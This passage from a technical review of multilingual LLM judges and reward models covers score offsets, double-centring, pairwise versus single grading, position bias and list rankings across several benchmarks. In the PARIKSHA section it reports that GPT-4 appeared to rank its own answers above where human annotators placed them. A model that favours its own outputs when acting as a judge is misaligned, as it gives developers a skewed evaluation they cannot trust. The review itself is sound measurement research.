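| Chat-Hard | 43.0 points | 13.0 points |
| Reasoning | 20.1 points | 7.5 points |
| Safety | 36.9 points | 12.2 points |

The correction removed all of the variation between the language averages because it subtracts each language's average from its scores. Zhou and colleagues present this result as confirmation that one number per language captures the shift, but the subtraction would produce the same result even if that were false.

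The remaining gaps have at least two causes that no single offset can fix. Scores are more spread out in some languages than in others, and translation changes the scores of some answers more than others. The second cause accounts for 18.8% of the variation left after the correction. Chance also contributes, because the gap compares the two most extreme of 23 languages, with only about 100 answers in each.

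The method relies on parallel data. If a developer calculated the offsets from ordinary Hindi and English conversations, and the Hindi answers really were worse, the correction would raise the Hindi scores and hide the difference. Separate thresholds for each language also depend on identifying the language correctly, which is unreliable when a text mixes languages.

### Double-centring a panel of judges

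An offset corrects one evaluator at a time. When several judges have scored the same items, a developer can also compare their shifts. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, use this comparison to make the order of the judges the same in every language, without human labels. The method ranks the judges, not the chatbots or agents they evaluate.

In the main experiment, six judges scored the same software agents' work on 55 programming tasks, with prompts in eight languages. GPT-4o gave the highest average scores in English, Chinese and Turkish, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the highest in the other five languages. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o's average was 35.6 points above GPT-5.4's in English and 11.3 points below it in Spanish. Of the 15 pairs of judges, 7 changed order between languages. Mahmood and colleagues call a judge's overall level its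 "skill", but here a high rank means only that a judge gave high scores, so a lenient judge would outrank a strict one even if the strict one was right.

The correction estimates how far a judge's average in one language departs from what its overall level and the general level of that language would predict:

departure = judge's average in this language − judge's overall average − language average + grand average

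Subtracting this amount from the judge's scores in that language is called double-centring. The following invented averages show how it works:

| | English | Hindi | Judge's overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Judge B | 60 | 64 | 62 |
| Language average | 70 | 62 | 66 |

Judge A ranks first in English and Judge B in Hindi. Judge A's departure in English is 80 − 70 − 70 + 66 = 6, so its corrected English average is 80 − 6 = 74. The other departures are −6 for Judge A in Hindi, −6 for Judge B in English and 6 for Judge B in Hindi.

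| After correction | English | Hindi | Judge's overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 74 | 66 | 70 |
| Judge B | 66 | 58 | 62 |
| Language average | 70 | 62 | 66 |

Judge A now leads by 8 points in both languages, which is also its lead in the overall averages. The correction produces this result whatever the original scores were, so identical rankings on the data used for the correction are not evidence that it worked.

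Mahmood and colleagues therefore estimated the departures on some tasks and compared the rankings on others. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. Correcting for the departures raised the average tau between languages from 0.650 to 0.902. Six judges form 15 pairs, and the average number of pairs ranked in a different order fell from about 2.6 to 0.7. The correction therefore carries over to new tasks of the same kind. For a language left out of the estimation, the gain was much smaller, from 0.649 to 0.740.

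The researchers repeated the test with five judges on 1,500 M-RewardBench pairs in each of seven languages. This time they ranked the judges by how much higher they graded the chosen answer than the rejected one, which is closer to a measure of skill. Tau rose from 0.430 to 0.900.

Both results concern consistency. The main evidence that the correction makes verdicts more accurate comes from a sample of 100 of these pairs per language. Mahmood and colleagues averaged the five judges' margins for each pair and checked whether the panel preferred the answer the benchmark labels as better. The correction raised agreement from 68.7% to 76.6%.

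This gain is hard to reconcile with the method. In the example above, the language averages are 70 and 62 both before and after the correction, because the departures in each language add up to zero. The panel's average margin and verdict on each pair should therefore stay the same. Rounding is one possible explanation, because an exact tie counts as a miss and a tiny rounding error could turn a tie into a hit. Until the gain is explained, it is weak evidence that double-centring improves accuracy.

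Because double-centring leaves the language averages unchanged, it also can't remove any part of the shift Zhou and colleagues found that all the judges share. If every judge is half a point too generous in Hindi, all the Hindi scores stay half a point too high. If the Hindi answers really are better and all the judges recognise this equally, that difference stays too.

The method removes any advantage specific to one judge in one language. Suppose the numbers in the example are margins between good and bad answers, and Judge B does better in Hindi because its developers trained it on Hindi. The correction treats this real strength as an error and puts Judge A first, so a developer using the corrected ranking to choose a judge for Hindi would pick the worse one. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend the correction only when the aim is a single ranking for all languages.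 They advise using it only to check how far the ranking depends on language-specific differences when those differences may reflect real strengths.

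## Is comparing two answers more reliable than scoring one?

The two largest multilingual tests of this question found that LLM judges agree better with people when they see two answers together than when they score one. The size of the advantage is uncertain because it depends on how researchers treat ties, and the verdict in a comparison can depend on which answer comes first. Multilingual studies still use direct scoring more often than comparison. Of the 33 papers reviewed in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, 17 use direct scoring and 9 use pairwise comparison or ranking, including two that use both.

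### Grading two answers side by side

Whitehouse and colleagues tested eight LLM judges on about 1,770 pairs of answers from MENLO, their dataset in 47 language varieties. In the pointwise setting, the judge saw a prompt, one answer and a rubric, and graded the answer from 1 to 5. In the pairwise setting, it saw both answers in random order and graded each.

The researchers inferred the judge's preference from its two grades rather than asking it to name a winner, and counted equal grades as a tie. Preference accuracy is the share of these wins, losses and ties that matched the human ratings. They also calculated macro-F1 over the five grades, which measures how well the grades themselves match the human ones.

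| Judge | Preference accuracy, one answer | One answer plus three graded examples | Two answers | Macro-F1, one answer | Macro-F1, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.5% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 23.1 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.2% | 42.9% | 59.1% | 28.5 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% | 37.2% | 50.5% | 22.3 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 27.9 | 37.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42.2% | 41.2% | 56.3% | 25.6 | 36.1 |
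| o3 | 45.1% | 44.7% | 58.7% | 26.5 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4o | 42.9% | 45.9% | 58.0% | 26.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7% | 44.0% | 59.2% | 32.2 | 38.5 |

Every judge did better when it also saw a second, unlabelled answer. Preference accuracy rose by 10 to 18 points and macro-F1 by 6 to 12. Adding three graded examples to the pointwise prompt (one poor answer, one middling and one good) changed preference accuracy by less than 3 points in either direction and raised macro-F1 by about 4 points on average, compared with 9 for the second answer. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that the second answer gives the judge something to anchor its grades to.

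A rubric can also serve as an anchor. The researchers tested the judges without the criteria, giving them only the names of the five grades. The full rubric raised macro-F1 by 4.3 points and preference accuracy by 2.5 points for single answers, but raised each by only about 1 point for pairs. GPT-4.1 gained the most, with its macro-F1 on single answers rising from 22.3 to 32.2. Even so, all eight judges did better on both measures with two answers and no rubric than with one answer and a full rubric. A team without a good rubric for its task therefore has another reason to show the judge two answers.

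Comparing two answers doesn't give a judge knowledge it lacks. In the pairwise setting, Qwen3-4B had a macro-F1 of 43.1 on tone but only 22.5 on localised factuality, which covers matters such as how families prepare for a local holiday. The other judges also did worst on localised factuality. If neither answer describes the holiday correctly, the judge can't learn from them what is missing.

These judges date from 2024 and 2025. Later models may grade single answers better, which would leave less for a second answer to add.

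### How much of the gain comes from fewer ties?

This test has three possible outcomes, so a judge that picked win, loss or tie at random would be right a third of the time. A judge that gave every answer a 4 would be right only on the pairs that people had rated as ties. The pointwise accuracies of 37% to 45% are therefore no worse than random guessing, even though they are below 50%.

Ties may also explain part of the gain. Suppose a judge gives most answers a 4 when it sees them one at a time. Many pairs will then tie, even when people clearly preferred one of the answers. If the judge sees both answers together, it may notice a difference and separate the grades. The following invented example has 100 pairs, of which people rated 25 as ties:

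| Human ratings | Judge's grades | Graded separately | Graded side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | Tie | 15 | 5 |
| Tie | One answer wins | 10 | 20 |
| One answer wins | Tie | 35 | 5 |
| One answer wins | Same answer wins | 28 | 49 |
| One answer wins | Other answer wins | 12 | 21 |
| **Preference accuracy** | | **43%** | **54%** |

Accuracy rises by 11 points because the judge picks a winner more often, not because it is better at telling which answer people prefer. Where both the judge and the people pick a winner, the judge is right 70% of the time in both columns (28 of 40 and 49 of 70). Picking a winner more often also produces more wrong verdicts.

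How far this applies to MENLO depends on how often the judges gave tied grades when they graded answers separately and when they graded them side by side. Whitehouse and colleagues report tie rates for another experiment, in which judges graded answers from two versions of a small model side by side. GPT-4.1 gave tied grades to 10.8% of those pairs and Qwen3-32B to 6.7%, so ties were rare when the judges saw both answers. Tie rates for the same answers graded separately would show how many ties side-by-side grading removed.

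The gain in macro-F1 suggests that fewer ties are only part of the explanation. Macro-F1 is calculated from the grades, not the inferred preferences, so a judge can't raise it just by giving the two answers different grades. Its grades have to match the human ones more closely. A cleaner test of how well the judge identifies the better answer would be its accuracy on pairs where both it and the annotators picked a winner.

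### Agreement with people in ten Indian languages

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two formats in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions per language, half of them about local culture. One Kannada question was why film actors don't become prominent in politics in Karnataka the way they do in neighbouring states. Between 12 and 20 language models answered the questions in each language.

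GPT-4 and three human annotators then evaluated the answers in both formats. For pairs, they chose the better answer or declared a tie. For single answers, they graded linguistic acceptability and task quality from 0 to 2 and hallucination (made-up content) as 0 or 1. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators fairly well on pairs but less well on single answers, especially in Bengali and Odia. The annotators agreed moderately with one another on pairs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, so a kappa close to 1 is not a realistic expectation for a judge.

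GPT-4 generally gave higher scores than people did, which may explain part of the difference. If a judge gives every answer one point too many, it will often disagree with people about single answers. When it compares two answers, the extra points cancel out, just as score shifts between languages do. Better agreement on pairs can therefore come from this cancellation as well as from better judgment of the answers.

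People and GPT-4 also followed different procedures when scoring single answers. Annotators could tick a box to mark an answer as gibberish, which automatically gave it the lowest score, while GPT-4 graded each of the three criteria in a separate call. These differences could have lowered agreement on single answers for reasons unrelated to the format.

GPT-4 still appeared to favor its own answers when it compared answers instead of scoring them one at a time. It ranked itself at or near the top in most of the pairwise rankings, while human annotators ranked it in the upper middle. In the rankings based on single scores, it rated itself very highly, while the annotators placed it in the middle. GPT-4 also declared fewer ties than the annotators did.

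Pairwise evaluation also required more judgments. In Hindi, 20 models produced 400 answers, and grading them on the three criteria took 1,200 grades. Comparing every pair of models on every question took 3,800 comparisons, plus 380 repeats to check for consistency.

### A conflicting result in Bashkir

In a study of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, scoring single texts seems to have been more reliable than comparing pairs. Arabov and Khaybullina (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, had three small open judges evaluate 126 texts from six models. The judges scored single texts from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence and language correctness, and also compared texts in pairs. Three native speakers rated 100 texts on the same criteria. Arabov and Khaybullina conclude that the pairwise results reverse the order given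 by both the single scores and the native speakers.

| Model | Native speakers, mean score | Judges, mean single score | Judges, wins–losses–ties | Judges, share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 3.28 | 2.61 | 16–0–20 | 44.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.52 | 2.62 | 18–0–16 | 52.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 2.22 | 2.46 | 12–5–17 | 35.3% |
| DistilGPT2 | 1.75 | 2.36 | 9–4–21 | 26.5% |
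| GPT-2 base | 1.68 | 2.41 | 1–23–14 | 2.6% |
| GPT-2 medium | 1.36 | 2.06 | 1–25–12 | 2.6% |

(The judges' mean scores average the three published criteria.)

The supposed reversal concerns the top two models, YandexGPT and Mistral. Native speakers clearly preferred YandexGPT, but judges scoring one answer at a time put it ahead only on grammar, by 2.89 to 2.83, and put Mistral slightly ahead on the other two criteria. Mistral had the higher win rate in the comparisons, but neither model lost any, so any comparison between the two must have been a tie. The difference in win rate therefore comes from comparisons with the other four models, and Arabov and Khaybullina did not test whether it was statistically significant.

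They suspect that the judges favoured longer texts in the comparisons, but did not control for length or test the idea. It is plausible, since LLM judges are known to prefer longer texts. This bias can also affect single scores.

Across all six models, the pairwise results are slightly closer than the single scores to the native speakers' ranking. The pairwise results swap the top two models and tie the bottom two. The single scores also swap the top two, by less than 0.01, and place GPT-2 base above DistilGPT2. On language correctness, the single scores rank GPT-2 base first, while native speakers ranked it fifth.

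In both formats, the judges missed much of what the speakers noticed. The speakers' scores for the models on individual criteria ranged from 1.16 to 3.82, while the judges' ranged only from 1.89 to 2.89, and 50 of the 107 comparisons ended in a tie. Across individual texts, the judges' single scores for language correctness did not correlate significantly with the speakers' scores. The study provides stronger evidence that these judges are weak in Bashkir than that comparing is worse than scoring.

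### Position bias and order swapping

Suppose a test for position bias shows a judge 100 pairs in both orders. The judge is right both times on 60 pairs and wrong both times on 10. On the other 30, its verdict flips, so it is right once and wrong once. Its accuracy then depends on how the researchers count the flips:

| Method | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count each flip as half right | (60 + 15) / 100 | 75% |
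| Count each flip as wrong | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Leave out the flips | 60 / 70 | 86% |

Showing each pair only once, in random order, would also give about 75% on average. But if all the flips favour the first answer, accuracy is 90% when the better answer always comes first and 60% when it always comes second. So accuracies for two languages are comparable only if the researchers ordered the answers and counted the flips the same way.

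When a judge changes its verdict after two answers swap places, the cause may be position bias or chance. If 30 verdicts change and all 30 favour the answer shown first, the judge has a strong preference for that position, whereas an even split between first and second shows no overall preference. Showing each pair twice in the same order would measure how often the judge's verdicts change by chance.

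The favoured position can also depend on the task. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six judges compare English texts in both orders. One collection consisted of reading passages for schools, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and the other of student essays with human grades. When GPT-5.4 mini changed its verdict, it favoured the first text in 97% of cases for the passages but 3% for the essays. The figures were 89% and 2% for Ministral 3 14B, and 100% in both collections for Gemma 3 4B.

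A judge's preference for the first or second answer can reverse between two tasks in the same language, so an English test is a poor guide to that judge's position bias in Hindi. The amount of bias may also vary by language, since swapping the order of the answers in Yin's test changed more verdicts in Chinese than in English.

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. Watts and colleagues instead repeated 10% of their pairs in reverse order. This is enough to estimate how often verdicts flip, but it does not correct verdicts on the other 90%. The team also placed each model's answers first and second equally often, so that a preference for one position would not favour any model overall.

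### When flipped verdicts matter

A high rate of flips does not necessarily make a ranking unreliable. Brocai and Becker argue that flips occur mostly on pairs of similar quality, where a wrong verdict has little effect. They use the Bradley-Terry model, replacing the difference in reward scores with the difference in strength between texts A and B.

With a gap of 0.2, A should win 55% of the time, so a win for B is not surprising. With a gap of 3, A should win 95% of the time, so a win for B is strong evidence of an error. Flipping one verdict changes the log-probability of the data by the size of the gap, but a raw flip rate counts every flip equally.

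They first tested the argument in a simulation. All the simulated judges agreed with people on 60% of pairs, but some spread their errors evenly across pairs, while others made more of them on distant pairs. The rankings got worse as more of the errors fell on distant pairs, even though pairwise agreement stayed the same.

The real judges also flipped mainly on close pairs. The table shows the results for the reading passages, with each pair's distance taken from the teachers' ranking.

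| Judge | Same verdict in both orders, all pairs | Closest quarter | Most distant quarter | Correlation with teachers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.76 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

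Gemma 3 4B gave consistent verdicts on only 22% of pairs, yet its ranking was almost as good as that of GPT-5.4 nano, which was consistent on 78%. Each text took part in many comparisons, and a flipped verdict counted as a tie, so the consistent verdicts were enough to produce a reasonable ranking.

Across the six judges and two collections, consistency on the most distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with the quality of the ranking. Consistency on all pairs correlated at 0.56, which was not statistically significant, but with only 12 data points a moderate relationship could easily fail to reach significance. The results are stronger evidence for testing distant pairs separately than for ignoring the overall flip rate.

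Brocai and Becker found virtually no strict preference cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In most of the inconsistent triples, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. These made up 3.6% to 29.3% of all triples, depending on the judge and collection.

Such a triple can be reasonable. Suppose the true qualities of three answers are 4.0, 3.7 and 3.4, and a judge can detect only differences of at least 0.5. It will call the first two a tie and the last two a tie, but correctly prefer the first to the third. Counting flips as ties may also have hidden some strict cycles that would appear if the judge saw each pair in only one order.

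Brocai and Becker used only English school texts, but their argument also applies to tests in other languages. If pairs in one language are closer in quality than those in another, a judge will probably flip more often there even if it understands both languages equally well. Frequent flips on pairs with an obvious difference are more worrying. A developer could therefore include some easy pairs in each language, such as a correct answer paired with one that misses the question.

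Close pairs still matter when each verdict is used individually. A ranking can average out errors over many comparisons, but when a developer uses a judge to label training pairs, each error becomes a wrong label. Two strong chatbots will also produce many close pairs, and flipped verdicts can then decide which one ranks higher.

### Single scores can also depend on order

Scoring one answer at a time avoids bias from the order of the answers, but the grades in a rubric are also listed in an order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treat these grades as options in a multiple-choice question. They gave six open judges the same answers with the five grades listed in ten orders, so that each grade appeared twice in every position. A judge without position bias would choose each position about 20% of the time.

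On a set of English news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose both about equally often. This position bias also appeared with two, three and nine grades. When a judge scored several criteria in one call, their order also affected the scores.

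These biases can change which answer wins. When several models had answered the same prompt, listing the grades in a different order changed the top-scoring answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. The order can therefore affect which answer a developer selects when using single scores for best-of-N sampling.

Averaging each answer's scores over ten different orders, rather than ten runs in the normal order, improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. The gain was 0.075 to 0.083 for GPT-OSS-20B but about 0.02 for GPT-OSS-120B, which had little bias to correct. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave roughly two-thirds of the improvement.

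Xu and colleagues meant the ten repeats to separate the effect of removing bias from that of averaging out noise. But their default temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, was 0, so repeating the same prompt would usually give the same score and leave little noise to average out. If they kept the default for this test, some of the gain may come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from removing position bias.

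## What changes when a judge ranks a whole list?

Best-of-N sampling needs the best of several answers, and other uses need a full ranking. Developers can get either by having a judge score each answer separately, compare answers in pairs, or rank all the answers in one prompt. In an English test, large LLM judges picked the best of four answers more often when they ranked all four together than when they graded each one separately, but rewording the question easily changed their rankings. There is much less evidence from other languages.

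### Three ways to get a ranking

A set of n answers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the cost of comparing every pair rises much faster than the cost of scoring each answer. In this table, an answer counts again each time the judge reads it:

| Method | Calls for 4 answers | Calls for 8 answers | Answers read, 4 | Answers read, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each answer, then sort | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
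| Compare every pair | 6 | 28 | 12 | 56 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | 12 | 56 | 24 | 112 |
| One list prompt | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| List prompts with each answer once in every position | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |

A developer who needs only the winner can run a knockout, which takes three comparisons for four answers and seven for eight. However, a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer. Comparing every pair gives each answer several chances, but the verdicts may form a cycle that no ranking can match.

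Ranking a whole list in one prompt takes less compute than comparing every pair separately, but the judge has to read more text at once and choose among more possible orders. If each answer has 1,000 tokens, a list of eight has 8,000, while a pair has 2,000. Two answers have 2 possible orders, four have 24 and eight have 40,320.

The judge may also return an invalid ranking. If it ranks four answers as "B, D, A, B", it repeats B and leaves out C. The developer can ask again, which requires another call, or put C last, even though C may be the best answer. Position bias is also harder to correct, because four answers can appear in 24 orders. Rotating the list so that each answer appears once in every position takes four calls and covers only four of those orders.

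### From pairwise accuracy to best-of-four accuracy

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to lists. It gives each answer a strength, s = e^r, where r is its score. It then treats a ranking as a series of choices, first from all the answers and then from those that remain. The probability of the order A, B, C, D is:

P(A, B, C, D) = s_A / (s_A + s_B + s_C + s_D) × s_B / (s_B + s_C + s_D) × s_C / (s_C + s_D)

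Suppose answer A has a strength of 4, and three other answers, B, C and D, each have a strength of 1. A beats any one of them with probability 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. It ranks first among all four with probability 4/(4 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 4/7, or 57%. The exact order A, B, C, D has a probability of 4/7 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 10%.

The same evaluator can therefore have 80% pairwise accuracy and 57% best-of-four accuracy. If the three comparisons were independent, A would win all of them 0.8³ = 51% of the time. Under Plackett-Luce, each win makes the next more likely. After A beats one rival, it has an 83% chance of beating the second, and after two wins it has an 86% chance of beating the third. Multiplying 0.80, 0.83 and 0.86 gives 57%.

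| Accuracy against each rival | Best of 4, Plackett-Luce | Best of 4, independent | Best of 8, Plackett-Luce | Best of 8, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 44% | 34% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 57% | 51% | 36% | 21% |
| 90% | 75% | 73% | 56% | 48% |

Real evaluators may not follow either model. With 80% pairwise accuracy, best-of-four accuracy could be as high as 80% if all the errors fall on the same prompts, or as low as 40% if A never loses to more than one rival on any prompt. A developer who plans to select the best of several answers should therefore measure best-of-N accuracy directly.

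### RewardBench 2 and questions with several right answers

RewardBench 2, the English benchmark from Malik and colleagues, uses best-of-four accuracy for five of its six subsets. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. The subsets test factuality, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), mathematics, safety, focus on the question, and ties.

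Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Part of this drop may come from choosing among four answers instead of two. Under the Plackett-Luce model, an evaluator that picks the right answer from a pair 90% of the time would pick it from a set of four 75% of the time, even if each wrong answer were no harder to reject. The newer prompts are also meant to be harder, and the benchmark totals don't show how much of the drop comes from each cause.

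The leading models in 2025 had different strengths:

| Evaluator | Overall | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B (reward model) | 73.9 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 97.6 | 76.5 |

The ties subset covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". An evaluator should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another. Suppose it gives "red" 5.0, "green" 2.0 and "brown" 1.0. The order is acceptable, but the evaluator loses part of its score because the gap between the two right answers (3.0) is larger than the gap between "green" and "brown" (1.0). In reinforcement learning, a model would gain more reward for switching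 from "green" to "red" than for correcting "brown" to "green".

A list prompt that requires a strict order doesn't allow such a tie. The judge has to rank either "red" or "green" higher, and that arbitrary choice can easily change from one call to the next.

Researchers also run RewardBench 2 in different formats. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes judges that receive all four answers in shuffled order and pick the best. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), the judge scores the answers over several calls, and an answer wins only if its mean score is higher than all the others. Both papers leave out the ties subset. Their accuracies are not directly comparable, because an equal top score counts as an error in the second format and can't occur in the first. Shuffling matters because the dataset lists the right answer first.

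### The same English answers in different formats

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested reward models and LLM judges on 1,097 sets of four English answers. Each set answers the same request in four styles, and each answer has its own prompt for which it is the best choice. In one set about armed robbery, a terse legal definition suits someone preparing court documents, while a long, casual explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers. An evaluator that always prefers the same style would be right on only one prompt in four.

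Each prompt also comes in three phrasings with the same meaning. Zhou and Li measured how often an evaluator put the four answers in exactly the same order for all three.

| Evaluator | Format | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy | Same order for all three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | List | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
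| Qwen3-235B | Single grades | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | List | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Single grades | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

Zhou and Li calculated pairwise accuracy from the scores or rankings, so no LLM judge compared just two answers. The test therefore compares ranking a whole list with grading answers one at a time, not with judging pairs directly.

The best evaluators picked the right answer from four about half the time, somewhat more often than the 44% that Plackett-Luce predicts from 70% pairwise accuracy. Differences in difficulty between prompts could explain this. An evaluator with 100% pairwise accuracy on half of the prompts and 40% on the other half would average 70%, but its best-of-four accuracy under Plackett-Luce would be 100% on the easy half and 18% on the hard half, or 59% on average.

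Five LLMs judged the answers both as a list and one at a time, and all five were more accurate with the list. This held even for writing tasks, where four answers average about 5,800 tokens in total. On those tasks, Qwen3-235B picked the best answer 43.3% of the time when it ranked a list and 25.5% when it graded each answer separately.

Ties probably explain much of this advantage, because a judge that has to put a list in order can't leave two answers tied. The judges graded single answers with whole numbers from 1 to 10, and Zhou and Li counted equal grades as errors. With single grades, Llama 3.1 8B had a pairwise accuracy of 30.0%. If it did at least as well as guessing on the pairs with different grades, at least 40% of its comparisons were ties.

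A finer scoring scale also removes ties. Zhou and Li asked Qwen2.5-7B whether each response was good and used the log-probability of "YES" as the score. Its best-of-four accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 36.8% when it ranked lists and 20.0% when it gave whole-number grades. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. The yes/no prompt also asked a different question, so the scale may not account for the whole gain. Still, a judge can do better by scoring responses one at a time than by ranking a list.

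*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example of how ties can make a judge less useful for choosing the best answer. Four answers to one prompt have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same top score, a random choice has an expected quality of about 0.74, and most of the possible gain is lost. The judge's scores can still correlate well with true quality over the whole dataset if they separate easy prompts from hard ones, but choosing among answers to the same prompt depends only on differences within that prompt.

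### How unstable are list rankings?

Qwen3-235B and the Skywork reward model had almost the same accuracy, but the reward model gave the same order across all three phrasings more than three times as often. Only 1.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's list rankings stayed the same. Zhou and Li attribute the instability to the difficulty of choosing among 24 possible orders in one pass.

Position bias may also contribute. Zhou and Li shuffled the answers before each list prompt, so their order could change along with the phrasing. Keeping the order the same for all three phrasings would isolate the effect of the wording. Shuffling doesn't affect a reward model.

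The measure is also very strict. Each prompt has one right answer but no right order for the other three. A judge that always put the right answer first and ordered the rest at random would repeat its whole ranking in only 1 of 36 cases (2.8%). That instability would do no harm in best-of-N sampling, which uses only the top choice. The low figures for list prompts therefore don't show how often the judge's top choice changed.

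Ties can have the opposite effect on single grades, making a judge look more stable than it is. A judge that gave every answer an 8 would be useless for selection, but it would produce the same order every time if the software always broke ties in the same way. Zhou and Li do not explain how they ordered tied answers, so the 40% and 42% for single grades may overstate how stable those judgements were.

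### Small judges in all three formats

Wang and colleagues tested all three formats on 1,313 prompts from RewardBench 2, using 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters. On average, the models picked the right answer 21.0% of the time from lists, 19.7% from pairwise comparisons and 17.3% from single grades, all below the 25% expected from guessing.

Single grades worked best for five models, lists for another five and pairwise comparisons for three. Only 9 of the 39 combinations of model and format beat guessing, and the best, Qwen3-8B with single grades, reached 32.2%.

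Some scores were so far below 25% that poor judgement can't easily explain them. In mathematics, Qwen3-4B scored 3.2% with lists but 35.7% with single grades. OLMo 2 1B averaged 1.7% with pairwise comparisons. A model that named a valid answer at random would do much better, so these models may often have returned no usable verdict. Wang and colleagues limited every response to 512 tokens, which may have cut off models that reason at length before they answered.

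For small judges, a comparison of formats may therefore measure how well they produce the required output as much as how well they judge. The results provide little evidence on whether a capable judge does better with pairs or lists. Wang and colleagues also note severe position bias in the list rankings.

### Five Chinese answers per prompt

In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) built CheemsBench, a Chinese benchmark with five model-written answers per prompt. It uses 1,146 prompts from public datasets and 1,346 instructions from real users. Human annotators provided all the labels.

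Annotators compared three answers at a time. Each prompt had five such tasks, which went to different annotators and together covered all ten pairs of answers. Wen and colleagues then combined the results into one ranking, giving answers the same rank when the verdicts on them formed a cycle. For example, if one annotator put answer 2 above answer 3 and another did the reverse, the two answers would share a rank.

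This procedure avoids forcing an order where annotators disagree, but it also hides the disagreement, because a tie in the final ranking may mean either that all annotators found two answers equally good or that they had opposite preferences. Of the 24,920 possible comparisons in the benchmark, 17,600 remain after excluding ties, so about 29% of the pairs have no preferred answer.

Wen and colleagues report pairwise accuracy, which scores each remaining comparison separately, and exact match, which requires an evaluator to get every comparison for a prompt right.

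| Evaluator | Public prompts, pairwise | Public prompts, exact match | User instructions, pairwise | User instructions, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.4% | 32.9% | 74.8% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 16.3% | 72.7% | 30.0% |
| CheemsRM | 85.7% | 50.8% | 83.2% | 43.1% |

The Skywork model ranked three pairs in four correctly but got the whole ranking right for only one prompt in three. If its errors were independent, it would have got only about 15% of the rankings right, since the public prompts have about 6.8 comparisons each and 0.754 to the power of 6.8 is roughly 0.15. The comparisons are not independent, because a reward model that scores A above B and B above C must also score A above C. Errors may also cluster on difficult prompts.

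The team trained its own reward model, CheemsRM, on preferences it had collected with a similar procedure. The model's lead may partly reflect a closer match with the annotators' criteria.

The same Skywork model reaches 93.8% on RewardBench in English. Wen and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that reward models have considerable room for improvement in Chinese. However, the benchmarks differ in prompts, answers and labels as well as language. CheemsBench may contain more answers of similar quality, which would be harder to rank in any language.

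Wen and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict how well a reward model selects answers. They had 26 reward models choose the best of 32 answers on three tasks, including one with 87 new Chinese instructions and human ratings. CheemsBench scores correlated more strongly with the results than scores from either of two English benchmarks, RewardBench and RMB. The correlation was weaker when GPT-4o labeled the same Chinese prompts, so the human labels seem to matter. The test does not isolate the effect of having five answers per prompt.

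CheemsBench covers only Chinese, and the reward models it tests score answers one at a time. It measures how well those scores reproduce a human ranking, but it doesn't test whether an LLM judge would do better with all five answers in one prompt.

### Do rankings match across languages?

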